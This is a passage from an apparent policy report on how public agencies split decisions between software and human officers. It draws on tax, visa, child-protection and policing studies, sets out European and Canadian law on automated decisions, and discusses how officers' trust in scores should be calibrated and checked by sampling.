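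This comparison also partly answers the objection that the researchers judged the formulas against the same kind of estimate they had trained them on. They got almost identical results on properties they had kept out of the training data, which rules out simple memorisation. But if the assessors share a mistaken belief about some neighbourhood, the formulas will have learned it and the test will count it as correct.

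Better data would probably not have reversed the audit result, since the researchers calculated that even a machine-learning model would have increased detected evasion only moderately. Detecting evasion is harder than valuing property. Location and size alone explained 86 per cent of the variation in property values (on a logarithmic scale), and an owner can't easily disguise either. A firm that evades tax chooses what to declare, but an experienced officer may know that lorries come every night to a warehouse where the firm reports little activity.

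Researchers using Italian data on sole proprietors have been more optimistic about software for choosing audits. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues estimate that replacing the least promising 10 per cent of audits with a model's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 per cent. Italy's records covered all sole proprietors. The proposal is also less ambitious than Senegal's, because officers would keep the most promising 90 per cent of their choices. But the estimate comes from past audits, so it does not account for officers who leave the software's cases until last.

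That reluctance matters because the two decisions need different things from officers afterwards. Once a formula has valued a property, the treasury can send the bill even if the officer disagrees with the figure, but an audit selection still needs someone to do weeks or months of work. Automatic approval of a visa applicant's eligibility is like the valuation, while a fraud flag on a benefit claim is like the audit selection. An agency that has tested only automatic approvals has learned little about how its flags will perform. Under the cost rule described earlier, the officers' error rate for flagged cases should be measured on their work on flagged cases, not on cases they chose themselves.

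The revenue from accurate valuations still depends on whether owners pay. The simpler formula increased the tax assessed by 68 per cent, but payments rose by 15 per cent. Only about a quarter of owners paid anything.

### When officers see the machine's answer

In Senegal, either officers or a formula made each choice. Many agencies instead show officers a score and let them decide, hoping that the two together will do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments on such combinations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

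When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two tended to beat either one, possibly because people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make its results worse. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so AI probably now outperforms people on more tasks.

Senegal's results fit this pattern only loosely. The audit officers did better than the score, but they did not find significantly more evasion when they were given its warning signs. In the property study, the researchers did the reverse and fed the officers' valuations into the formula, which raised the share of its estimates within 30 per cent of market value from 58 to 63 per cent. The officers' valuations therefore contained some useful information, but not much, and a formula was needed to give them the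 right weight.

A technical fault at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it easier to study whether officers can catch a machine's mistakes. Officers there use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. Because of the fault, some of the score's inputs were miscalculated, and officers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that officers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were not just ignoring the tool, because their decisions had changed after it arrived.

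Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the US bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the overrides were no better than random.

The two findings are compatible. The hotline officers had the call and the family's records, which probably showed them when a score made no sense. The judges were mostly disagreeing with an algorithm that was working normally, so they had to predict more accurately than it did what a defendant would do next. Officers may therefore be good at noticing that a score is badly wrong but not at improving on a reasonable one. An agency could ask officers who override a score to record what it missed, and later check which kinds of reasons turned out to be right.

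Two recent trials in child protection tested whether a risk score improves officers' decisions when the officers keep full authority. In *Better Together?* (2025), teams deciding which of 4,681 reported families to investigate could see a risk score for a randomly selected group of the families. The score drew on records that the teams could already see. The teams did not have to look at the score, but they did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

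The other trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, in the United States. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found that when supervisors saw a score, they arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Foster care itself may explain some of the fall, since a child who has left home is less likely to be reported as mistreated there. Both trials tested whether a score helps officers. Neither let the score decide alone, which would be hard to justify with children's safety at stake, so they cannot show whether officers using a score decide better than the score would by itself.

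An agency can also divide the cases between officers and software instead of having both work on each one. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that if Senegal particularly wants to avoid overvaluing cheap properties, officers should value those that the formula places in the cheapest fifth, and the formula should value the rest. This would cost more than using the formula alone. The tax assessed would be 463 times the cost of the valuations, compared with 798 times for the formula alone and 133 times for officers alone.

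A weakness of the plan is that an officer would see a cheap property only if the formula identified it as cheap. The formula would miss 17 per cent of cheap properties, likely including those it overvalues most. Owners of the missed properties would have to complain to get an officer's attention, but in the experiment, owners visited the tax office, complained or appealed over only about 4 per cent of properties.

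## When does the law require a human decision?

So far this report has assumed that the agency itself divides decisions between software and officers, by comparing costs and error rates. In many countries, legislation limits that choice. The limits seldom depend on whether officers decide better than software, so they often require a different division from the one the agency would choose.

### Germany: does the officer have a choice?

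Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an agency to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the agency has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces the section in its wording of April 2026.

An officer must decide whenever the agency has discretion or a margin of appreciation, even if software could predict the officer's decision 99 times in 100. Discretion here means a choice of outcome, as when an agency "may" waive a late fee. A margin of appreciation means that the courts will largely accept the agency's view on whether a vague condition is met, such as whether an exam answer is adequate.

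The German test therefore differs from a test of whether a case is routine. An office that always waives the fee for a first offence makes predictable decisions, but it still has discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, write that automating a discretionary decision may be lawful if the circumstances leave only one acceptable outcome, and is a borderline case if internal guidelines already bind the officers' choice.

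A decision can leave the agency no choice and still be hard to put into software. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest". German courts review this condition in full, so in law it has one right answer. The legislative history does not support the view of some scholars that section 35a also reserves such decisions for officers.

The section has had little practical use so far. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name only the broadcasting fee notice and vehicle registration as examples. Bavaria has dropped the restriction on discretion from its digital law, which instead requires agencies to check their algorithms regularly and to offer people advice and hearings with a human.

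### German tax returns and the box for objections

German tax law has its own code, the Fiscal Code, which sets a looser test. Since 2017, section 155(4) has allowed tax offices to assess a return by software alone unless there is cause for an official to handle it personally (official English translation, 2017, published by juris).

A return can reach an official in four ways. The risk management system may flag it, in which case an official must review it. An official may select it. It may be chosen at random, since section 88(5) requires random selection. Or the taxpayer may explain why an official should look at it, using a field that section 150(7) requires on the form. Filling in that field counts as cause for an official to handle the return.

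The field lets taxpayers point out unusual cases that no threshold can detect. A taxpayer who rents half a barn to a theatre company and doesn't know how to declare the income knows that the case is odd, even if every number on the form looks ordinary. Canada's immigration department rejected a similar opt-out in its internal playbook, partly because it would slow processing. The German version may slow processing less than a general opt-out would, since the taxpayer has to give a reason. The field won't catch people who are hiding something, because they will leave it empty, so only the other three routes can find them.

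The code requires the random selection, which serves as a quality sample, to include "a sufficient number of cases" but gives no figure. Tax offices must also check regularly whether the risk system is meeting its objectives, and they must keep its details secret if publishing them could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that the risk system exists to uphold a principle of German administrative law, the agency's duty to investigate the facts for itself. Using software that accepted every return without checking it would breach that duty.

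Some of the burden still moves to the taxpayer. Figures that employers and insurers send to the tax office count as the taxpayer's own statement unless he or she contradicts them on the return, so someone who doesn't notice a wrong salary figure has legally confirmed it. The office can also issue an automated decision without the usual prior consultation.

### Finland and Austria: before the decision or after it

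Finland's general rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 May 2023. According to PRH, the Finnish patent and company registry, software may decide a matter when it needs no case-by-case consideration, or when an officer has already settled the parts that do. The second condition allows a single case to be divided between an officer and software. In the housing benefit example, an officer could decide whether two adults live as a couple, and software could then calculate the benefit and issue the decision. Canada's visitor-visa system uses the opposite order, with software approving eligibility before an officer finishes the case.

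Finland divides cases by the work they require, whether or not the law calls that work discretion. The couple question has a correct answer, but someone has to weigh evidence to find it. The Finnish government excluded asylum applications from automation entirely because they require individual examination and an overall assessment, according to a text on the planned legislation that IEU Monitoring carries.

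Finland also restricts the technology. Hirvonen (2023) describes the bill as limited to rule-based automation, and Traficom, the transport and communications agency, confirms that it does not use learning AI for automated decisions. Canada's visitor-visa rules would be hard to classify under this limit, because software derived some of them from past decisions.

Varma, a Finnish pension insurer, tells its customers in *Automated decision-making* that an applicant must also be able to demand a correction of the whole decision. Finnish Customs can use approve-only automation even at this stage. Software may grant a request for review, but an official always issues an adverse answer.

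Austria has gone much further. Until this year, a human had to approve every Austrian administrative decision (Cornelißen, 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). On 23 September 2026, the lower house of parliament voted to let agencies issue written decisions fully automatically, using either fixed rules or AI. The upper house agreed on 8 October, according to the parliamentary press release *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026). The law takes effect once the government promulgates it.

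Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, a newspaper report, adds that the law extends to cases involving discretion or a margin of appreciation, which Germany excludes. The government describes a narrower scope. A regulation must first name the areas in which agencies may automate, and the state secretary responsible, Alexander Pröll, told a parliamentary committee that only mass decisions qualify, such as those on similar subsidy applications. APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026) reports that a ministry official assured the same committee that AI would not weigh evidence. Whether these assurances hold depends on the regulations that future ministers write.

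Austria's main protection comes after the decision. The recipient has two weeks to object and need not give reasons. An objection cancels the decision retroactively, and the agency has to decide again. Agencies must also label automated decisions, test each system before use, keep checking that its decisions are lawful, and be able to intervene at any time. On this basis, the government's announcement, *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (APA-OTS, 2026), promises that a human always has the last word.

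That promise holds only for people who object. They can object without giving reasons, which is about as easy as a remedy can be and helps someone who can see that a sewer charge is wrong. It helps much less if the person doesn't understand the calculation or opens the letter in the third week. In the Senegalese property experiment, few owners complained or appealed, although many valuations were far off. Nobody objects to a subsidy granted by mistake, so only the agency's own checks can catch those errors.

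### Canada: how much harm could the decision do?

Canadian law is much less specific about the type of decision. Section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act lets officers use an automated system to make decisions if the minister has made the system available to them, and it does not limit this to approvals. The immigration department's commitment never to refuse anyone by software is therefore a policy, which the department could change without Parliament's approval.

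The tighter limits come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire described earlier, and the result places the system at one of four levels. In the directive's 2024 wording, Level I decisions tend to have reversible and brief effects, while Level IV decisions have irreversible and perpetual effects. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene. The department's most senior official must also approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

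The Canadian approach can reverse the German result. Waiving a small late fee involves discretion but does little harm, so Canada would let software do it and section 35a would not. Ending someone's only income when they reach a fixed age involves no discretion, so a German statute could let software do it, but a Canadian department might well have to keep an officer on the decision.

Tying safeguards to harm makes sense because officers then spend their time where mistakes do the most damage. But a department scores its own system, and a low score saves it money. The immigration department rated the effect of its visitor-visa system on people's rights as "little to no impact". A refused visitor can apply again, so the effect looks reversible, but it isn't for someone who missed a funeral because of the refusal.

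### When a signature is not enough

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) underlies the German, Finnish and Austrian laws. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Agencies mostly need the last of these exceptions, which is one reason governments have been passing statutes on the subject.

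Much depends on the meaning of "solely". If an officer glances at a score of 91 and clicks "refuse", a human has formally made the decision. German law does little to restrict tools that produce such scores, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note, although officers may stop using the discretion the law gives them.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as an automated decision, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would be properly answerable, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have to explain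 a decision it had not made.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer welcome the aim but cite a commentator who thinks the judgment may weaken people's protection. It is fairly easy to tell whether a human took part in a decision, but difficult to prove how strongly they relied on a score, particularly for the person affected.

The objection is a good one, and counting how often officers agree with the score doesn't answer it. An officer who agrees 98 times in 100 may be rubber-stamping, or may have checked every file and found the score to be right. An agency can learn more from what officers do when the score is wrong. When a fault produced wrong scores at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, officers followed them less often than correct ones. An agency with evidence like that could seriously argue that its officers make the decisions. Most agencies don't have it, though they could get it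 by testing officers on closed files with altered scores.

The judgment concerned a private company and a bank, and it does not make every triage score a decision. A score that moves a file to a slower queue may not affect anyone significantly enough to count, but a fraud score that leads an office to stop a benefit payment almost certainly would.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes the general prohibition on making significant decisions by software alone. It keeps strict conditions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, an organisation may rely on software alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging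 this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A token signature should therefore not count as meaningful involvement in Britain either, but this matters less there because full automation is usually allowed anyway. The British approach resembles the Austrian one, except that an objection in Britain doesn't cancel the decision by itself.

A European Commission proposal from November 2025 goes partly in the same direction. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. A company could then rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. The change would make little difference to agencies, because the exception for decisions that legislation authorises would remain.

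### ETIAS: an exception rate written into a border

In the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), for example, the legislature itself designed the division of work between software and officers. ETIAS covers visitors who need no visa for short stays in most of Europe. They fill in a form online, and the software compares it with EU and Interpol databases, a watchlist, and a set of screening rules. The rules combine characteristics such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation to identify applicants who may pose a security, migration or health risk.

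If the system finds no match, it grants the authorisation automatically. If it finds one, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, checks whether the match is genuine, since two people can share a name and a date of birth. If the match is false, the applicant receives the authorisation. Otherwise, the application goes to officers in one of the member states, who can ask for documents or an interview. They must assess each applicant individually and may not refuse anyone automatically because a screening rule matched. A refused applicant receives reasons and can appeal.

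Statute thus limits ETIAS to automating approvals, whereas in Canadian immigration the same limit rests on a promise. In 2025 the EU scheduled the launch for the last quarter of 2026, so ETIAS has no real operating record yet. The Commission has forecast that more than 95 per cent of applicants will get a positive answer within minutes. That would leave less than 5 per cent as exceptions, compared with about 60 per cent on eligibility in Canada's 2018 pilot. But the applicants are very different, since those using ETIAS come from countries whose citizens the EU already admits without a visa. To approve them, the software only has to find no reason for doubt.

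The exceptions will be harder to decide fairly. An officer who receives a file knows that something matched, but may learn little about the applicant from the match. Suppose 2 per cent of the people who match a screening rule overstay. The rule might be well worth having if the general rate is 0.2 per cent, but 98 of every 100 people it picks out would still go home on time. The duty to assess each person individually exists for those 98, and it protects them only if officers can obtain information the rule did not use.

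### Why insist on a person?

Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, bases the case for human decisions on individual justice, the idea that an agency should assess each person on their own merits, without generalising from other people. A learned model cannot do this, because it works by generalising from other people. If 95 per cent of past claimants with the same recorded facts were ineligible, the model gives the next one a low score, whatever else is different about that claimant. An officer can consider whether a fact nobody foresaw should affect the decision. On this view, human judgement has value apart from accuracy, so a more accurate model doesn't remove the need for it.

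German lawyers call the same concern *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or fairness in the individual case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer use the term to explain why tax law suits automation better than police law.

Officers also generalise. An officer who distrusts first-time travellers with modest savings is applying a rough statistical rule, probably a worse one than the software's. Attention to the individual can also lead officers to consider facts that should not count. The officers in Dakar who gave a lower valuation when they heard that the owner was retired had no legal authority to do so. Individual justice is therefore a good argument for human decisions where the law leaves room for unforeseen facts, but not where the law requires only a measurement. Germany's discretion test makes roughly this distinction.

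A more modest argument for human decisions rests on reasons and appeals, since a refused applicant needs something specific to correct or dispute. But software applying a written rule can give a precise reason, and some Canadian visa officers have pasted in stock paragraphs. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case from Austria about another credit-scoring company, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a bare formula is not enough. So the law can require reasons without requiring a human decision.

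Similarly, someone can be accountable for a system without signing every file, as is the Director General who approved Canada's visitor-visa rules. That official is in some ways better placed than an officer who signs hundreds of files a day, because the Director General can change the rule that caused a mistake. In Austria, Heute reports that automated decisions will no longer carry the name of a responsible person, and the Green member of parliament Süleyman Zorba complained that the law leaves responsibility for errors unresolved. Putting a senior official in charge helps only if somebody also checks the results. Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful even though many senior officials were in charge of it.

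Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers justifications of this kind and concludes that none supports a general right to have a human decide. He argues that people are often less accurate than machines, may give no real reasons, and sort others into categories as machines do. Huq proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He uses the term more broadly than statisticians do, to cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well as accuracy.

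The argument is strongest against laws that require an officer to decide every case from the start. Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit, and software would get 2 per cent of the claims wrong and officers 5 per cent. Requiring officers to decide every claim would raise the number of errors from 200 to 500, and some of the additional errors would harm the people the law is meant to protect.

A right to a human review after a refusal can reduce errors even if officers are less accurate than the software. Suppose the software refuses 1,100 of the claimants, 100 of them wrongly. If all of them ask for a review, and officers with the same 5 per cent error rate look at each claim afresh, the officers will correct 95 of the wrong refusals and wrongly approve 50 people whom the software had rightly refused. Errors among the 1,100 fall from 100 to 55. The benefit depends on officers starting afresh,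 but reviewers often go along with the machine's mistakes. It also shrinks if the wrongly refused are slow to ask for a review. Still, Huq's point about accuracy doesn't defeat this kind of right, which is the kind Austria and Britain have chosen.

Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision would be hard to enforce, because no applicant can tell from one letter whether a system is well calibrated. A court would need the results of quality samples, broken down by group, which the agency holds. Germany's Fiscal Code requires random checks but lets tax offices keep the details of the system secret. Canada's directive requires departments to publish information on how effective their systems are, yet the best public accuracy figures for the visitor-visa models date from February 2020. Someone who wanted to enforce the right against either agency would first have to sue for the evidence.

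## How does officers' confidence grow as exceptions decline, and when is it justified?

Applicants can rarely check an agency's error rates, and many of its officers never see them. Officers do see how many files reach them, and when that number falls, it is natural for them to conclude that the software is working well.

The argument for that conclusion starts with the agency running the software alongside its officers, who still decide every case. Staff compare the two sets of answers, examine the disagreements and correct the rules. The software then starts settling cases, and fewer go to officers as the rules improve. For a while officers recheck some of the settled cases, but they find little wrong and eventually stop.

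The early steps can give good grounds for confidence. Suppose that in a trial on 10,000 benefit claims, the software would have approved 6,000, and officers refused 90 of those. Senior officers then review the 90 without knowing which answer came from the software. They might decide that the software was wrong about 50, the officers were wrong about 30, and either answer was reasonable for the other 10. The agency has then found errors by both its software and its officers, and it knows which rule to fix if, for example, the software's errors came from ignoring second addresses.

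The trial works only if officers decide without seeing the software's answer, since otherwise their agreement proves little. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes such a tool as "silently deployed", meaning that it records its recommendations but shows them to nobody. Even then, the comparison misses claims that the officers and the software both got wrong. The agency also has to test a corrected rule on new claims, because it is easy to write a rule that fits the 50 old mistakes.

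Corrections can also create exceptions. The sensible fix for second addresses may be to send every such claim to an officer, which makes the software safer but gives officers more files. Once officers stop rechecking the cases the software settles, they get no more evidence about those cases. They still notice how many files arrive, but that number only measures their workload.

### Why people trust software or give up on it

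*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that something or someone will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated when it matches the automation's abilities. Trust that exceeds them is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

Trust should also be specific to the type of case and the law in force. An officer might rightly trust the software with ordinary study permit extensions but not with extensions for students changing college, and should trust it less from the day the law changes. An exception rate for a whole programme doesn't help officers make either judgement.

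Lee and See describe a loop between trust and use. People mostly learn what automation can do by relying on it, so they have little chance to learn to trust a system they already distrust. They monitor a highly trusted system less, so their trust may keep growing even if the system occasionally fails. After a fault, trust falls and recovers gradually. In one experiment, trust never fully recovered after the automation improved, possibly because people who had taken over the controls could no longer see how well the automation worked.

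Much of this evidence comes from simulated industrial plants, where an operator soon sees what a faulty pump does. A visa officer may never learn that a visitor overstayed, so the officer has even less evidence for correcting misplaced trust in an approval system.

When people do see errors, they can be unforgiving. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, usually their own. In one, participants played an admissions officer predicting how well business students would do. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Others made their own forecasts, did both, or did neither. All of them then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus.

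The model forecast better than people in every experiment. People made errors 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and 90 to 97 per cent larger in a task about airline passengers. But participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it perform. This tended to be true even of those who saw it do better than a person, who were 83 per cent of the 741 people who watched both make forecasts. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger mistakes mostly didn't lower their confidence in the person.

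These participants played for small bonuses and learned the right answer after every practice forecast. Officers' situation is different and depends on the kind of system. When software approves cases, officers don't see the files or the errors in them, so they are more likely to trust it too much. Distrust is more likely when software flags cases for investigation, because officers open each one and see every false alarm. Officers who distrust the software can also leave the work undone, as may have happened with some of the audits selected by algorithm in Senegal.

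One remedy is to give people some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. *From Satisficing to Artificing*, a study based on interviews with front-line officials, likewise lists the chance to modify a tool among five conditions that seem to influence its use. Most of these officials combined the tool with their own judgement, some avoided it, and few deferred to it. However, people may defer without noticing, or may not want to admit it. Being able to adjust a tool makes people more willing to use it even if their adjustments don't improve it, so their willingness is poor evidence that the tool deserves their trust.

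### Four reasons for a smaller pile

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 cases a year and its exceptions fall from 40,000 to 15,000. The software now decides 25,000 cases that officers used to decide. If it gets 2 per cent of these wrong, it makes 500 errors that no officer sees.

Officers see the same drop in exceptions whatever caused it, but the drop justifies trusting the software more on a given case only if the model got better at telling good applications from bad ones. Someone may instead have lowered the threshold. The cases may have become easier, for example because a higher fee put off people with weak applications. Or the software may be misclassifying novel cases as routine, as it would with the clients of the recruiter who supplies payslips.

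An agency that keeps its old software can separate some of these causes by running last year's model, at last year's threshold, on this year's cases. If that also produces about 15,000 exceptions, the cases have changed and the software has not improved. If it produces 40,000, the software or its threshold caused the fall, and running the new model at the old threshold gives a rough idea of which. Officers still have to decide some of the cases again, because neither test can distinguish a better model from one that is merely more confident, or an easy case from one that only looks easy.

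The agency may have been right to accept the 500 errors. At the invented prices used earlier, and assuming officers make no mistakes, avoiding 25,000 reviews at 30 each saves 750,000, while 500 errors at 600 each cost 300,000, so the agency gains 450,000. If each error costs 1,800, the errors cost 900,000 and the agency should have kept the reviews. An agency that accepts more errors in exchange for fewer reviews should tell its officers, who may otherwise take their lighter workload as proof that the software has become more accurate.

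### What 600 clean files can prove

A quality sample gives officers a much better reason for confidence than the exception rate does. Suppose officers fully re-decide 600 automatic approvals, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)^600.

When *p* is 0.5 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent. The agency can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 0.5 per cent. At that rate, 200,000 approvals could still include 1,000 errors.

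There may be far fewer errors, or none, but a clean sample of 600 files cannot rule out 1,000 errors in 200,000 approvals. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of files checked, so lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean files. A single error among the 600 would raise the limit to about 0.8 per cent, or nearly 1,600 errors.

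It also matters which files the agency samples. In the example above, the software settled 60,000 cases before the exceptions fell. If it gets 0.2 per cent of those wrong, that is 120 errors. Adding the 500 new ones gives 620 errors in 85,000 automatic decisions, or about 0.7 per cent. The agency could truthfully report that its software is 99.3 per cent accurate, even though the error rate is ten times as high among the newly automated cases as among the old ones.

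A sample of 600 from all 85,000 cases would include only about 176 of the new cases. The agency should sample the new cases separately, and 600 of them would typically contain about 12 errors. It should also sample small groups separately. If only 30 of the 600 files come from one country and all 30 have no errors, the error rate for that country could still be nearly 10 per cent.

All this assumes that the reviewing officers catch every error. If they catch only half, the upper limit on the true error rate after 600 clean files is about 1 per cent instead of 0.5. Hiding the software's approval from reviewers, as Canada's immigration department did, won't help them spot a convincing forgery. A clean sample also provides no evidence about rules that the agency changes afterwards.

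### Confidence lost and gained in police forces

From October 2021 to May 2022, West Midlands Police in England tested a dashboard in two units that manage offenders. It gave people previously charged with an offence a harm score, from "low" to "super high", based on factors such as how recent, frequent and severe their offending was. A separate machine-learning model predicted who would go on to cause more serious harm. Officers were meant to use both to choose people for a full risk assessment.

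For *Independent Report on the West Midlands Police RFSDi Harm Score*, Babuta (2022) interviewed 15 officers and staff and received 11 survey replies. None of the nine constables and sergeants who replied found the score or the model useful, but the two inspectors, who were more senior, found both useful.

The constables and sergeants complained that the dashboard rated too many people as high-risk. One constable found 900 high scorers in a single area and did not intend to go through them all. Another pointed out that some high scorers were already in prison. Officers also complained that the dashboard missed people. One sergeant was managing young people who posed a significant risk but were not among the high scorers when the trial began. One interviewee said that missing dangerous people (false negatives) "discredits the info for me personally".

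Some of the distrust had little to do with accuracy. One constable waited up to five minutes for a single person's record to load, and a sergeant was as confused after an hour's training over Skype as before it.

Babuta could not establish whether the reported errors were real, because the only evidence was officers' own judgement. The force had also not decided in advance how to measure success. But some of the gaps arose because the dashboard left out people arrested but not charged, reportedly on the advice of the force's ethics committee. It also used only the force's own records, so a prolific burglar who moved in from another area would not appear.

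Better training could have prepared officers for these gaps. Lee and See cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one.

The inspectors' confidence needs as much scrutiny as the sergeants' distrust. One inspector was "very confident that it's identifying the right people" after recognising names on the list and tracing their scores to intelligence records. These checks could confirm that the list included some of the right people, but not show who was missing. The evaluation also quotes an inspector saying that the force had "de-selected" many people based on the score. If the sergeants were right about the missing names, some of those people may have needed supervision. The force could have checked by fully reassessing a random sample of them.

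Babuta found too little evidence to support wider use and suggested that the inspectors were more positive partly because they had helped to develop the system. The survey is good evidence of how visible errors can damage confidence, but not of how confidence grows as exceptions fall, because it was tiny and the dashboard gave officers more names to check instead of settling cases.

In *Human Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville*, Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues describe a more encouraging case from two American police departments. Software identifies officers at risk of misconduct or other serious incidents so that supervisors can offer training or counselling. Charlotte's older system had at one point flagged nearly two-thirds of its officers in a year. With the new one, a single supervisor at headquarters would first review the top 5 per cent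 each month and forward only the flags that seemed to need attention.

The Nashville department first asked for predictions of any adverse finding, but these picked out too many people who went on to commit minor violations, such as breaches of uniform rules, so the developers changed the target to incidents serious enough for dismissal or a suspension of several days. The department had started with lists of 100 officers a couple of times a year, and it moved towards shorter weekly lists as it grew more comfortable.

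In Charlotte, the developers also met a focus group that included officers with doubts about the project. They write that the group cleared up misunderstandings, built trust and suggested useful things to measure. The developers planned to record when supervisors disagreed with the software and what happened later, so that the department could see the mistakes of both. This would address the double standard that Dietvorst and colleagues found, in which people punish a model for mistakes they forgive in a person. But this account comes from the developers themselves, who did not measure anyone's confidence.

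### What happens over several years?

The best studies of how people's use of a score changes over time are of judges, whose use of it declined. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson analysed more than one million criminal cases there in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that judges changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016.

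In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) that the scores influenced sentences, but that judges appeared to use them less over time. The researchers found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, so the judges may have had little reason to keep using them.

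The studies show that people can become more familiar with a tool without relying on it more, but they don't refute the claim that officers grow more confident as exceptions decline. Neither study measured trust directly, and a judge might ignore a score for political reasons or out of habit. The judges also decided every case, whereas an officer in an automated agency never sees most cases.

Trials rarely examine how behaviour changes with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 did. They propose separating the immediate effect of first getting an algorithm's help from a habituation effect, which is the further change from having had that help all along. The two add up to the overall effect. If a tool prevents five errors per hundred decisions at first, but habit later brings back three, the overall benefit is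 two fewer errors per hundred, and a trial that reports only that figure would not show the decline.

To separate these effects, a trial should include some people who always have the tool, some who never do, and others who start or stop using it at different times. An agency could do much the same by introducing its software in different offices on different dates. However, Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. An agency that keeps correcting its rules would find it hard to tell whether its officers or its software had changed, so it should leave the software unchanged during the trial.

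Nobody appears to have tracked both a group of officers' confidence and the software's errors as the officers' exception rate fell. The claimed mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from case reports and research on other kinds of work.

Rising confidence would not in itself be a good result. In the child-protection trial *Better Together?*, teams did not follow the risk score mechanically, yet hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children for whom teams had access to the score. That is much stronger evidence that the teams used the score well than a high rate of agreement with it would have been.

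### Releasing software in stages, and taking it back

An agency can increase automation in steps, basing each one on measured errors rather than officers' comfort. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz, a non-profit that builds software for American prisons and probation services, releases a tool that transcribes meetings and extracts important information from them.

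| Phase | Officers and case managers testing it | What human reviewers check | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | Everything, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2 | Up to 5 | Everything, with an automated check alongside | 50 meetings |
| 3 | Up to 10 | 10 per cent, including everything flagged | 200 meetings |
| 4 | Up to 20 | A sample, plus an automated check of everything | None |

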